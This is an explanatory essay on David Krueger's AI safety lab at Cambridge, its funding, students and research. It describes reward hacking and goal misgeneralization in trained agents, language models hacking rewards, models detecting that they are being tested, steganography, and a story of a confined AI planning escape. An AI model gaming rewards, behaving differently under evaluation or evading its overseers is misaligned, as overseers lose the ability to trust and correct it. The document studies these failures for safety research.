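# The Krueger AI Safety Lab at Cambridge as a model for academic AI safety research

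## Why Krueger chose a university, and how the group started (2021–2023)

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, led the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) at the University of Cambridge from 2021 until he left for Montreal in 2024. Its members worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and on the safety of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks. Krueger wanted the group to train researchers as well as produce research. In 2021 many people who worried about advanced AI thought the place to work was a company such as OpenAI or DeepMind. Krueger disagreed and published his reasons, so we can compare his expectations for a university group with the results.

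Existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, was part of what drew Krueger to AI. On the 2024 panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* he said he had been thinking about x-risk for over 15 years and working in AI for about 11. He took his doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, he described advanced AI as a problem of global coordination in which technical research was unlikely to be decisive. That view would have given him less reason to choose an employer for how quickly it produced technical results.

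### How a professor's group works at Cambridge

Krueger joined the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL) in the Department of Engineering. CBL's members use engineering methods both to understand the brain and to build artificial learning systems, according to the University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* page. The lab's machine learning side was known for Bayesian methods, which treat learning as updating probabilities. Hernández Lobato (2022), in *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, put the Machine Learning Group at about 40 researchers in November 2022 and listed Krueger among the possible supervisors. KASL was therefore a small group within a larger one that had other interests.

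In a faculty-led group, one professor raises the money, admits the students and supervises them, while the university sets the rules for the degree. According to the University of Cambridge's *PhD in Engineering* page, applicants must name a supervisor. Students must meet their supervisor at least eight times a year. At the end of the first year they submit a 15,000-word report, and two assessors decide whether they may continue. They write a 60,000-word thesis, normally over three years, though the official length of the degree is three to four years.

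Students get their funding from university scholarships, outside fellowships and their supervisor's grants. In *PhD Programme in Advanced Machine Learning*, its guide for people applying in late 2020, the Computational and Biological Learning Lab promised every student partial or full funding for three years but gave four years as the typical length of the degree. The lab did not usually set topics in advance. Applicants sent a two-page proposal, but the lab told them that it was not binding and that most topics took shape over the first year. A professor who admits a student under these rules is therefore funding three or four years of work before either of them may know the topic.

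### The argument of March 2021

Krueger (2021), in *AI x-risk reduction*, wrote that he had leaned towards academia for more than three years before the Cambridge offer came. He acknowledged that companies offer more resources and fewer duties outside research. He also thought a company would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so people inside it might influence how it develops and releases the system. He called these good reasons to join a company, "but far from definitive".

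His main counterargument was that academics train more researchers. By his "quick estimate", an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, against about 3 for someone in industry. He expected the difference to compound. If every trainee went on to train others at the same rate, after ten years there would be 121 researchers in the academic's group (11 times 11) and 16 in the industry scientist's (4 times 4), counting the original mentors. The larger figure requires every graduate to immediately find a post from which to train ten more, but most people with doctorates never become professors. The estimate is more believable as a comparison of two mentors over one five-year period, though Krueger gave no derivation for it. It also counts everyone a mentor trains, including people who would have gone into safety research anyway.

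He also thought a professor could speak more freely, because he expected companies to discourage outspoken advocacy and to oppose any regulation that threatened their core business. He argued that a tenure-track post (which can lead to a permanent job) at a top-20 university carries more status than a research scientist job at a company, and that many academics regard employees of large technology companies with some suspicion. Both mattered to him because he thought "radical governance solutions" were probably necessary, along with political activism in alliance with critics of those companies.

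Krueger's temperament also favoured a university. He did not much like coding, did not consider himself a theoretician and did not want a boss. He had more ideas than he could pursue alone, and he liked the idea of spending his time managing, writing and giving talks. He still thought that anyone with a clear research agenda, and a well-examined belief that it would not advance nearly as far without them, had a strong case for doing the research directly. He did not think this described him, because all the technical research he could imagine doing himself seemed to him to have a fairly marginal effect on x-risk.

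Krueger's case for academia depended on timelines, meaning estimates of how many years remain before AI reaches a given level. He thought academia began to look like a clear win if 5 to 10 years were left, and that only someone quite confident of a shorter timeline should prefer industry. Counted from March 2021, that range runs from 2026 to 2031. A reader asked whether the range should be more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD, and Krueger said yes. This was a significant concession because new groups recruit people at that stage. For them, academia was a clear win only if AGI did not arrive until sometime between 2031 and 2036.

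Another reason Krueger planned for AGI being a decade or more away was that he thought there was more leverage in that case, whereas he was pessimistic about anyone's chances if it was close. Some readers later replied that work that assumes AGI is close is scarcer and should count for more.

### Objections

The most substantial reply came from Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter and works on AGI safety at DeepMind. Shah expected a field to grow more through good research, which opens up problems for others to work on, than through direct mentoring. He pointed out that students can get mentoring from an ordinary PhD programme. He also thought that early research matters more than later research, and that he would do better and faster work in industry. A company salary also lets an altruist give away more money. He found the argument about speaking out the most persuasive one for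 academia.

The main weakness in the 10-against-3 estimate is the one Shah raised about mentoring. If a future safety researcher can learn to do research in any good lab, a safety group adds only what the other lab would not have taught. Krueger replied about salary, which he had barely considered, and about the advantages of industry, whose importance he thought depended on the person and the kind of research. He did not address mentoring. He had also written that his arguments for academia generally turned out stronger than other people's arguments for industry, and that many of those people would probably agree. After Shah disagreed, Krueger softened the claim to say that people tended to leave these conversations thinking better of academia than before, and admitted that he was offering no evidence.

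Another commenter asked whether someone inside the project that eventually builds transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) would have more influence than someone outside it. Krueger agreed, but said it is hard to know in advance which project that will be. Someone else objected that jobs at top universities are much harder to get than jobs at companies. This hardly applied to Krueger, who already had his offer, but it makes his argument less useful as advice for others. He said he had been ready to move anywhere in the world, and would have reconsidered academia if no university in roughly the top 100 had wanted him.

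The objection about large models has held up best. A reader who knew natural language processing, which deals with software for human language, said many people believed that almost all the important work of the previous three years had come from industry. Safety research was moving the same way. For instance, "debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, was hard to test without a good language model. A professor concerned with safety might then do little useful research directly, and contribute only through graduates who left for company labs. Krueger suggested partnering with industry or lobbying governments for large sums. He was also more hopeful than most about toy problems, and thought that researchers might learn about big models from small ones by using scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size.

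Krueger returned to the subject in September 2022, about a year into the job. This time he suggested that people inside the companies might not find large models so easy to work with either. He had the impression that many operations were still clunky, that retraining was very expensive and that leadership steered people into large group projects. A commenter answering for DeepMind agreed that retraining was expensive and that the company favored large projects more than academia did, but called the rest mostly false, since colleagues had already written tools for the common tasks. Krueger later told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models.

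### The dispute over rigour

The 2022 follow-up also started an argument about how academic standards affect a field as young as alignment. Much alignment research was then published without formal peer review on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Krueger held that researchers can bring even ideas that academics do not yet take seriously into a university by treating them with enough technical rigour. He thought work that met academic standards was much more valuable, because other machine learning researchers can build on it and because progress is much harder to judge without such standards. He argued that the two websites lacked these standards and so resembled a less functional social science, in which, he had heard, fashion and celebrity strongly influence which research people admire.

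One reader strongly agreed, adding that ideas people call unpublishable usually turn out to need more explanation and better justification. But the same reader thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative work, which they considered an irreplaceable source of ideas even though much of it will be wrong. A commenter named Joe argued that if academics dismiss speculation because they prize rigour, the same rigour that produces visible progress also leaves some ideas unpursued, and this loss is easy to miss because nobody can point to those ideas. He proposed asking for clarity instead of rigour.

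Krueger argued that debates about notions such as "optimization" never become clear without rigour, because so much depends on details that nobody has stated. By rigour he meant either formal definitions and proofs, or experiments that researchers describe, run and interpret well. In his view, the LessWrong community had endorsed arguments that were "basically just wrong" because they relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. Another commenter objected that plenty of good writing in other fields is clear without proofs or experiments.

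I think Joe's point about invisible costs is right, but nobody in the exchange could say how large they are.

The most workable suggestion in the thread was to let the standard depend on the age of the idea. A very new idea can be loose, since its author mainly wants to know whether it is promising. Once an idea has a large literature and people keep talking past one another, it needs definitions and experiments.

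Krueger gave an example of that second stage in an interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023). In a classic LessWrong story, people confine a superintelligent AI so tightly that it answers perhaps one yes-or-no question a day. It studies the rounding errors of its own hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and plans an escape. Krueger's intuition was that this would not happen, and he wanted researchers to test it by measuring how much a system can infer about the world from very limited data. He also saw a risk that the story leaves out. A system that knows little beyond its narrow task might become far more capable soon after someone lets it out, because it would then have the data to tell which of its many possible pictures of the world is true.

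### The start-up money

Krueger needed money quickly because Cambridge made its offer after many deadlines for student funding had passed. An early grant of $200,000 for students and computing came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The fund expected to get up to $120,000 back. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in its *May 2021* (2021) payout report.

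Gleave's first reason was that he thought only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people doing technical safety research. Many PhD students who cared about safety ended up in labs that worked on something else. He estimated that a graduate of a safety lab would save between six months and a year that others spend afterwards on reading and clarifying their thinking. By that estimate, if Shah's objection holds and all ten of Krueger's hypothetical researchers would have gone into safety anyway, the group's training would save roughly five to ten years of work in total, which is useful but far less than ten extra careers. Gleave saw a larger but less certain benefit in reaching people with no link to effective altruism, both students who arrived with little exposure to safety and senior academics who might change their minds.

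Gleave also had doubts. The money was unrestricted, so Krueger could spend it on a student the fund would not have chosen, though Gleave thought Krueger had every incentive to choose well. Gleave considered Cambridge a good place for such a lab but would have been more excited about Stanford or MIT. He also thought mentors might soon no longer be scarce, as more senior safety researchers graduated and looked for faculty jobs. Even so, he judged that the grant "(barely)" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone.

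Krueger also needed computing power. Deep learning runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Gleave reported that the CBL had around two per student, scattered across small servers and workstations. A student there told him that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose managers come from the same grantmaking team, later wrote that Krueger's own lab had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state-of-the-art. That lab barely existed in early 2021, so both figures probably describe the CBL, which he was joining.

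Gleave had anticipated the largest early grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 for Krueger's group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which was the fourth-largest grant of the round. Six recommenders estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant, and the funders decided how far to defer to each recommender. The organisers designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about, so the size of the grant does not show that all six were. The decision was also not wholly independent of the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier one, because Oliver Habryka was a recommender in this round and a manager of that fund. The two funds had agreed that the first $120,000 of any such grant would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund.

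Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's research and published almost nothing about why. The three grants total $1.45 million, or $1.33 million if the $120,000 was returned out of Tallinn's money. In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $250,000 to a student from outside the UK for a PhD. At that price, $1.33 million would fund about five PhDs, before any spending on GPUs.

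Krueger received more funding in April 2022. The Good Ventures grant record *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him, under the heading of truthful and honest AI, among at least 24 researchers who shared $16.6 million, but does not break the total down by person. That month Good Ventures also recorded $40,000 for his collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. Almost all the money that can be traced to the group's first two years came from a small circle of donors who already worried about existential risk. His university post had freed him from a company's interests, but he still depended on these donors.

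### The first students

By 7 January 2023, when Trazzi published the interview, Krueger had seven PhD students. He had no alignment agenda for them to carry out, and found the word "agenda" "very grandiose". He had looked for talented people who understood machine learning, understood and cared about the problem, and would be pleasant and considerate colleagues. He then planned to "put them all together and just see what happens".

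This approach suits someone who values the researchers above any particular result, and it fits the CBL's custom of letting topics emerge. But seven students on seven subjects may not build on one another's work, and a funder cannot easily say beforehand what it is paying for. Krueger's Computational and Biological Learning Lab profile lists a wide range of interests, including reward modelling (training a system on a learned measure of what people want), the theory of why deep learning generalises, and preventing the release of harmful systems.

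Some students had support from outside the group. Lauro Langosco, who worked on alignment with Krueger, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2022. Bruno Mlodozeniec started on a joint Cambridge and Tübingen programme in January 2023, supervised by Krueger and the CBL's Richard Turner. Arrangements like these let a professor take on more students than the start-up grants would cover, but they make it harder to tell how much of each student's training to credit to one group.

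Krueger was still no more hopeful about technical solutions. He told Trazzi that he did not expect alignment research ever to reach the standard that existential safety requires. He thought most of the danger came from the trade-offs between safety and performance that developers make when they build and release systems, which better research would not remove. People would have to agree not to build or release certain systems, and that meant persuading many academics who were not yet convinced. Seven students in under two years was a respectable start towards ten in five years, but a Cambridge PhD takes three to four years, so a student who began in autumn 2021 would normally finish in autumn 2024 at the earliest.

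## What the group's research found (2021–2025)

Several of Krueger's students studied how reinforcement learning goes wrong. In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) tries out actions and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total numerical reward. Krueger summed up two of the papers in the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). One showed that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one. The other showed that "arbitrarily small errors" in a reward could make it unsafe to optimise.

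### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and the game rewards it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still played competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

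This is goal misgeneralization, where a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents did far better at collecting it in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. Agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and they kept using location as a guide until the training levels spread the cheese over quite a large region. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect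 keys they had no use for.

It was also hard to identify which wrong goal an agent had learned. The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun the critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, which suggests a goal of reaching the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

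The paper defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns low reward in the new setting and its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed routine. The researchers could calculate this only in a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They also deliberately built the misleading cues into the games, so the experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would.

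KASL deserves only part of the credit. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, brought the original team together, and Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently thought of the idea. Krueger joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment on the size of the cheese region, and did much of the writing. The published version lists him and Langosco at Cambridge, and other authors at Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind. The term came from Rohin Shah, who had argued against Krueger's case for academia.

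In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. But this agent kept learning in those levels, whereas the original agents first encountered them in the test.

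### Searching for the levels that matter

These remedies depend on training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such levels are very rare. Suppose they make up 1% of training, and an agent's return (its total reward) in any level lies between 0 and 1. Pursuing the wrong goal in every level then lowers the agent's average return by at most 0.01. If training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this one. The researchers prove more generally that when the share of these levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average return, some policy that pursues the wrong goal meets the stopping criterion.

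The proposed alternative uses regret, the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best return possible there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose only levels where doing so lowers its return. The researchers proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a given margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same environment. The proof assumes that the adversary can reach the levels that expose such failures and that the reward in those levels is reliable.

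The practical methods fell short of what the proof guaranteed but usually beat standard training. Standard training needed about 10% of the training levels to be ones that separate the goals in two of three maze games, and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the game with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The best one worked at every non-zero share the team tried, down to 0.001%, but it relied on a program that calculated the exact best possible return for each level. With a more realistic estimate of that return, the same method did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

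Two of the seven authors had clear links to the group. Usman Anwar was Krueger's PhD student at Cambridge, though Krueger had moved to Montreal by then. Karim Abdel Sadek, a joint first author at Berkeley and Amsterdam, had support from the ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge safety programme whose *2024 Mentors* page lists Anwar.

### Defining reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what its designers want, while doing worse by the true objective. It starts from a wrong reward, unlike the CoinRun failure, in which the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. Krueger and Joar Skalse of Oxford contributed equally to the paper. The other two authors were Nikolaus Howe of Mila and Krasheninnikov, a Cambridge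 PhD student who worked with Krueger and Richard Turner.

Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another in a given set can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable.

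| Policy | True return | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Proxy X is hackable because switching from C to B raises it from 2 to 3 while the true return falls from 3 to 2. Proxy Y is unhackable because, although it gives B and C the same value, it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

An agent that can randomise might choose between policies at the start, following A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. Its average true return is then 2.2, and its average return on proxy Y is 1.6. Switching from this mixture to B raises the proxy return to 2 but lowers the true return to 2. Proxy Y was therefore safe when the agent could only choose one of the three policies, but is hackable once it can mix them.

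The main theorem shows that this problem is almost unavoidable. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, if a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable, they must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

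Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that hardly randomise, because both sets contain open sets. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as all those that never randomise. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. This proves that such a proxy exists, but writing one down may still be hard. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others.

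The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts a loss of any size. If the proxy return never differs from the true return by more than some amount, raising the proxy return can lower the true return by at most twice that amount. Krueger's remark about arbitrarily small errors is therefore true only if any loss at all counts as unsafe. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

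A later theoretical paper, listed in Mila's *Portrait of David Scott Krueger*, examines how large the loss can be. It proves that a learned reward guarantees low regret if its average error on test data is low enough. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a policy to do badly. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for straying from its starting point.

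The 2022 paper's judgement that careful developers could usually avoid reward hacking is now out of date. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes hacks as behaviour that researchers have already observed in language models during reinforcement learning. Its experiments use a range of instructions, from asking the model to hack whenever it can to warning it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. The term has also broadened. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues but applies "reward hacking" to any effective but unintended way of getting reward, including the use of bugs in a training environment. Fixing such a bug may require changing the environment rather than the reward, a distinction that the formal definition does not draw.

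### Combining several reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse by human judgement. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a form of reward hacking.

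Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models are harder to fool than one. Thomas Coste, Anwar and Krueger were at Cambridge, and the remaining author, Robert Kirk, was at University College London. They trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order in which they saw the examples. The team compared three ways of combining the scores:

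- take the mean;
- take the lowest score;
- take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 4, 4 and 10, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher mean, 6 to 5, because of one model's high score, but the second has the higher lowest score, 5 to 4. The first answer's variance is 8, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 2, against 5 for the second.

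Because human judges are expensive, the team replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, a method from earlier work by Leo Gao and colleagues. The reward models being tested were much smaller, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs the team deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, since human judges disagree at about that rate.

The simplest test was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and returns the one that scores highest. Combining reward models of 44 million parameters, with n up to 12,500, raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Because the gold score comes from another model, these percentages don't directly show how many more answers people would prefer. With noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led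 to overoptimization, while the two cautious methods avoided it.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with full reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one reward model does not overrate a bad answer. These five shared their training data and pretrained starting point, so they could make the same mistakes.

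*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the problem with a different family of models and reduced the computing resources the remedy needs by giving one reward model three separate scoring heads. Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four members, but the 2024 team chose three because it understood them to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth. Neither team tested a policy model with more than 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the gain in a leading commercial model is unknown.

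### A student-led research agenda

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) was a large collaboration, with 42 authors from 23 institutions. Anwar, still a PhD student, is the first author. The paper credits 14 people with major contributions, all from outside Cambridge, and lists 16 others as advisers, including Krueger and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Only six authors gave Cambridge as their affiliation. The format probably helped to recruit so many specialists, since each challenge can be read on its own.

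The agenda sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a doctoral thesis. Some of the challenges are gaps in scientific understanding. For example, nobody could fully explain how language models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, and benchmark results could not show whether a model had failed because it lacked an ability or because it was misaligned. Others concern methods, such as making models resist attacks and checking whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. The rest are about society, including whose values a model should follow and who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. The agenda also suggests that governments use their influence over computing to strengthen independent academic research.

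The paper was partly a rebuttal to the view that machine learning research with any impact now needs more resources than academics have. Listing open questions cannot settle that argument, because researchers must still answer them on academic budgets. The paper left out speculative risks and predicted that progress in language models would make some of its questions obsolete. At least two of its concerns have held up. It warned that testing AI agents individually would not make groups of agents safe, and the 2026 paper on multi-agent coding systems studies reward hacking in such groups. It also warned that a model's written reasoning could mislead. Anwar's personal website, *Usman Anwar*, lists monitoring such reasoning as his recent focus, along with a paper on how to define steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary text, in language models.

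### Research that fits a small budget

Most of this work needed little computing. The reward hacking paper is mainly proofs, and the example it explores with software has two states and four policies. The goal misgeneralization experiments used small games, and the agenda mainly required its authors' time. Open Philanthropy once recommended a £5,000 grant for Anwar's research with Krueger.

The ensemble paper came closest to the limit of the lab's computing power. For best-of-n sampling, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours (29 days) on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The lab was short of GPUs, and the team gave limited computing as its reason for stopping at 12,500 answers per prompt.

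Money was only part of the reason for using toy problems. Krueger had been hopeful about them from the start. The minimax regret paper had co-authors at Berkeley and Google DeepMind and still used small mazes. The researchers wanted to control exactly how often the right and wrong goals called for different actions, which nobody can do with text from the internet. In the same year, FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, listed on its page *Usman Anwar* a study of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The study reports the first evidence from inside such an agent that it had learned to plan ahead without anyone building in a model of the game.

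Small experiments were useful for showing that a failure was possible and defining it precisely enough for others to study. They were much less useful for predicting how much of a remedy a different system would need. For example, 2% of levels was enough to fix the failure in CoinRun but not in two of the three mazes.

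## What became of the group and its students (2023–2026)

In 2023 Krueger began to act on his belief that research would not be enough. He initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, along with many AI professors. Mattila, who interviewed him in April and June 2026, reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments.

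Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023. Krueger joined its founding team as a research director and left in early 2024, after about six months. He left partly because he could not continue his public outreach while he worked there, a drawback he had expected of a company job.

His other main reason was that the institute concentrated on technical research and safety testing, which he did not think mature enough for the risk. He told Mattila that such testing gives false assurance and will predictably break down. As an example, he said that in a recent release Anthropic could not evaluate its models properly and was fairly sure they could detect that they were being tested. This is a good reason to distrust tests that find no problems, but a weaker reason to give up testing. A model may behave well only because it has detected the test, but a test that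 uncovers a dangerous ability is useful to a government even if the method misses others.

### Montreal and Evitable

In 2024 Krueger became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a core academic member of Mila, where he had trained. He also received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* describes these chairs as a source of stable funding for research and for training new researchers. KASL had lacked such funding. He does not seem to have rebuilt a group of the same size, as his Mila profile lists one PhD student and one collaborating researcher.

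In November 2025 Krueger announced Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to a copy of his homepage, he is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students. His Mila profile does not mention any leave.

According to its fundraising page, Evitable planned to start 2026 with articles, videos and message testing. By the autumn, it wanted to make the US midterm elections a referendum on whether to continue developing frontier AI. It had so far been self-funded. Private donors had tentatively committed $40,000, and it expected money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which had helped to start KASL. Evitable acknowledged that the campaign could do harm by polarising the debate along party lines or damaging the reputation of the wider AI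 safety community. Such reputational damage would also affect academics working on safety.

### Why he stopped relying on research

Krueger was already pessimistic about technical solutions in January 2023, when he said "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved" in the interview with Trazzi excerpted in *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. By December he was arguing that solving alignment would not be enough. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) asked his audience to suppose that everybody woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now, and he thought AI that faithfully served each user might have a similar effect. If AI served its developer instead, it would be more as if only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had woken up smarter, and power would become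 extremely concentrated.

He called another of his arguments the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what its owner wants. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy. The developer then has a strong incentive to deploy it, because the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger imagined a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner does not have to pay for any of them.

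This argument is awkward for a lab like KASL because, if Krueger is right, partial progress on alignment could make a dangerous deployment more likely. How much this matters depends on whether customers, insurers or regulators would penalise a useful but untrustworthy system, a factor his thought experiment leaves out.

Krueger did not tell the audience to abandon technical work, but he wanted much more of it to support governance. He thought safety researchers should learn from the AI ethics community, which he said almost none of them understood well. He also warned that society might have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time".

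He had also changed his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive, telling Mattila in 2026 that it would probably come within four years, so by about 2030. Four years is still within the range for which he had thought academia a clear win, but it is shorter than the range he had accepted for someone just starting a PhD. A student who began in autumn 2026 would finish in 2029 or 2030, at about the time he expects superhuman AI.

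### The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025 Krueger posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he had co-written about how humans could lose control without any AI system seizing it. He explained to Mattila that companies and governments do not automatically serve human interests. They do so to some extent because they keep one another in check and because they need people to run them, but AI could remove that need.

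The mechanism is competition. Once an AI makes better business decisions than a manager, a company that keeps the manager falls behind, and its shareholders might sue. People and countries that refuse to delegate to AI lose power to those that delegate more. The winners get richer, but only by letting AI decide what to do with their money. In the extreme case, successful companies go on producing for one another after no humans are left, with AI systems as both workers and customers.

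Krueger compared stopping this process to stopping the use of fossil fuels. Everyone could stop in principle, but each participant has a reason to continue, and there may be no obvious moment to intervene. Making each AI system obey its owner would help, but it would not be enough if every owner told their system to maximise profit.

Mattila objected that people are very good at resisting technology, even against their own interests, citing North Korea and the billion people living in extreme poverty. Krueger replied that places that do not adopt AI will be easy targets for those that do. Mattila also suggested that democracies could share the gains from AI while keeping humans in control. Krueger accepted that things could still turn out well, even on the present course, but thought extinction more likely than not.

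The weakest step in the argument is the one from delegating decisions to losing power. An investor who hires a fund manager makes fewer decisions but can still take the money back. For the argument to work, taking back delegated decisions must become so disadvantageous that hardly anyone does it, and people must also fail to agree on rules that would reduce the disadvantage for everybody. Krueger finds both plausible, but they are forecasts about institutions, and none of KASL's experiments with small games and reward models could test them.

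### Limits on AI chips

Krueger proposes removing the means of building advanced AI. He told Mattila that a rule requiring humans to make certain decisions would need unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI on their own computers. Advanced chips and the factories that make them are much more concentrated, so governments could get rid of them and leave consumer electronics alone. In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger compared this with controls on nuclear weapons and argued that it should attract more political will because superintelligence does not exist yet. He admitted that he did not know if it was the best plan, but said he had not heard a better one.

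Mattila worried mainly that enforcement would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and he thought those who want such powers must first show that extinction is plausible. The plan also has a technical weakness, because it leaves personal computers in place and so works only if software that can run on them stays below the dangerous level.

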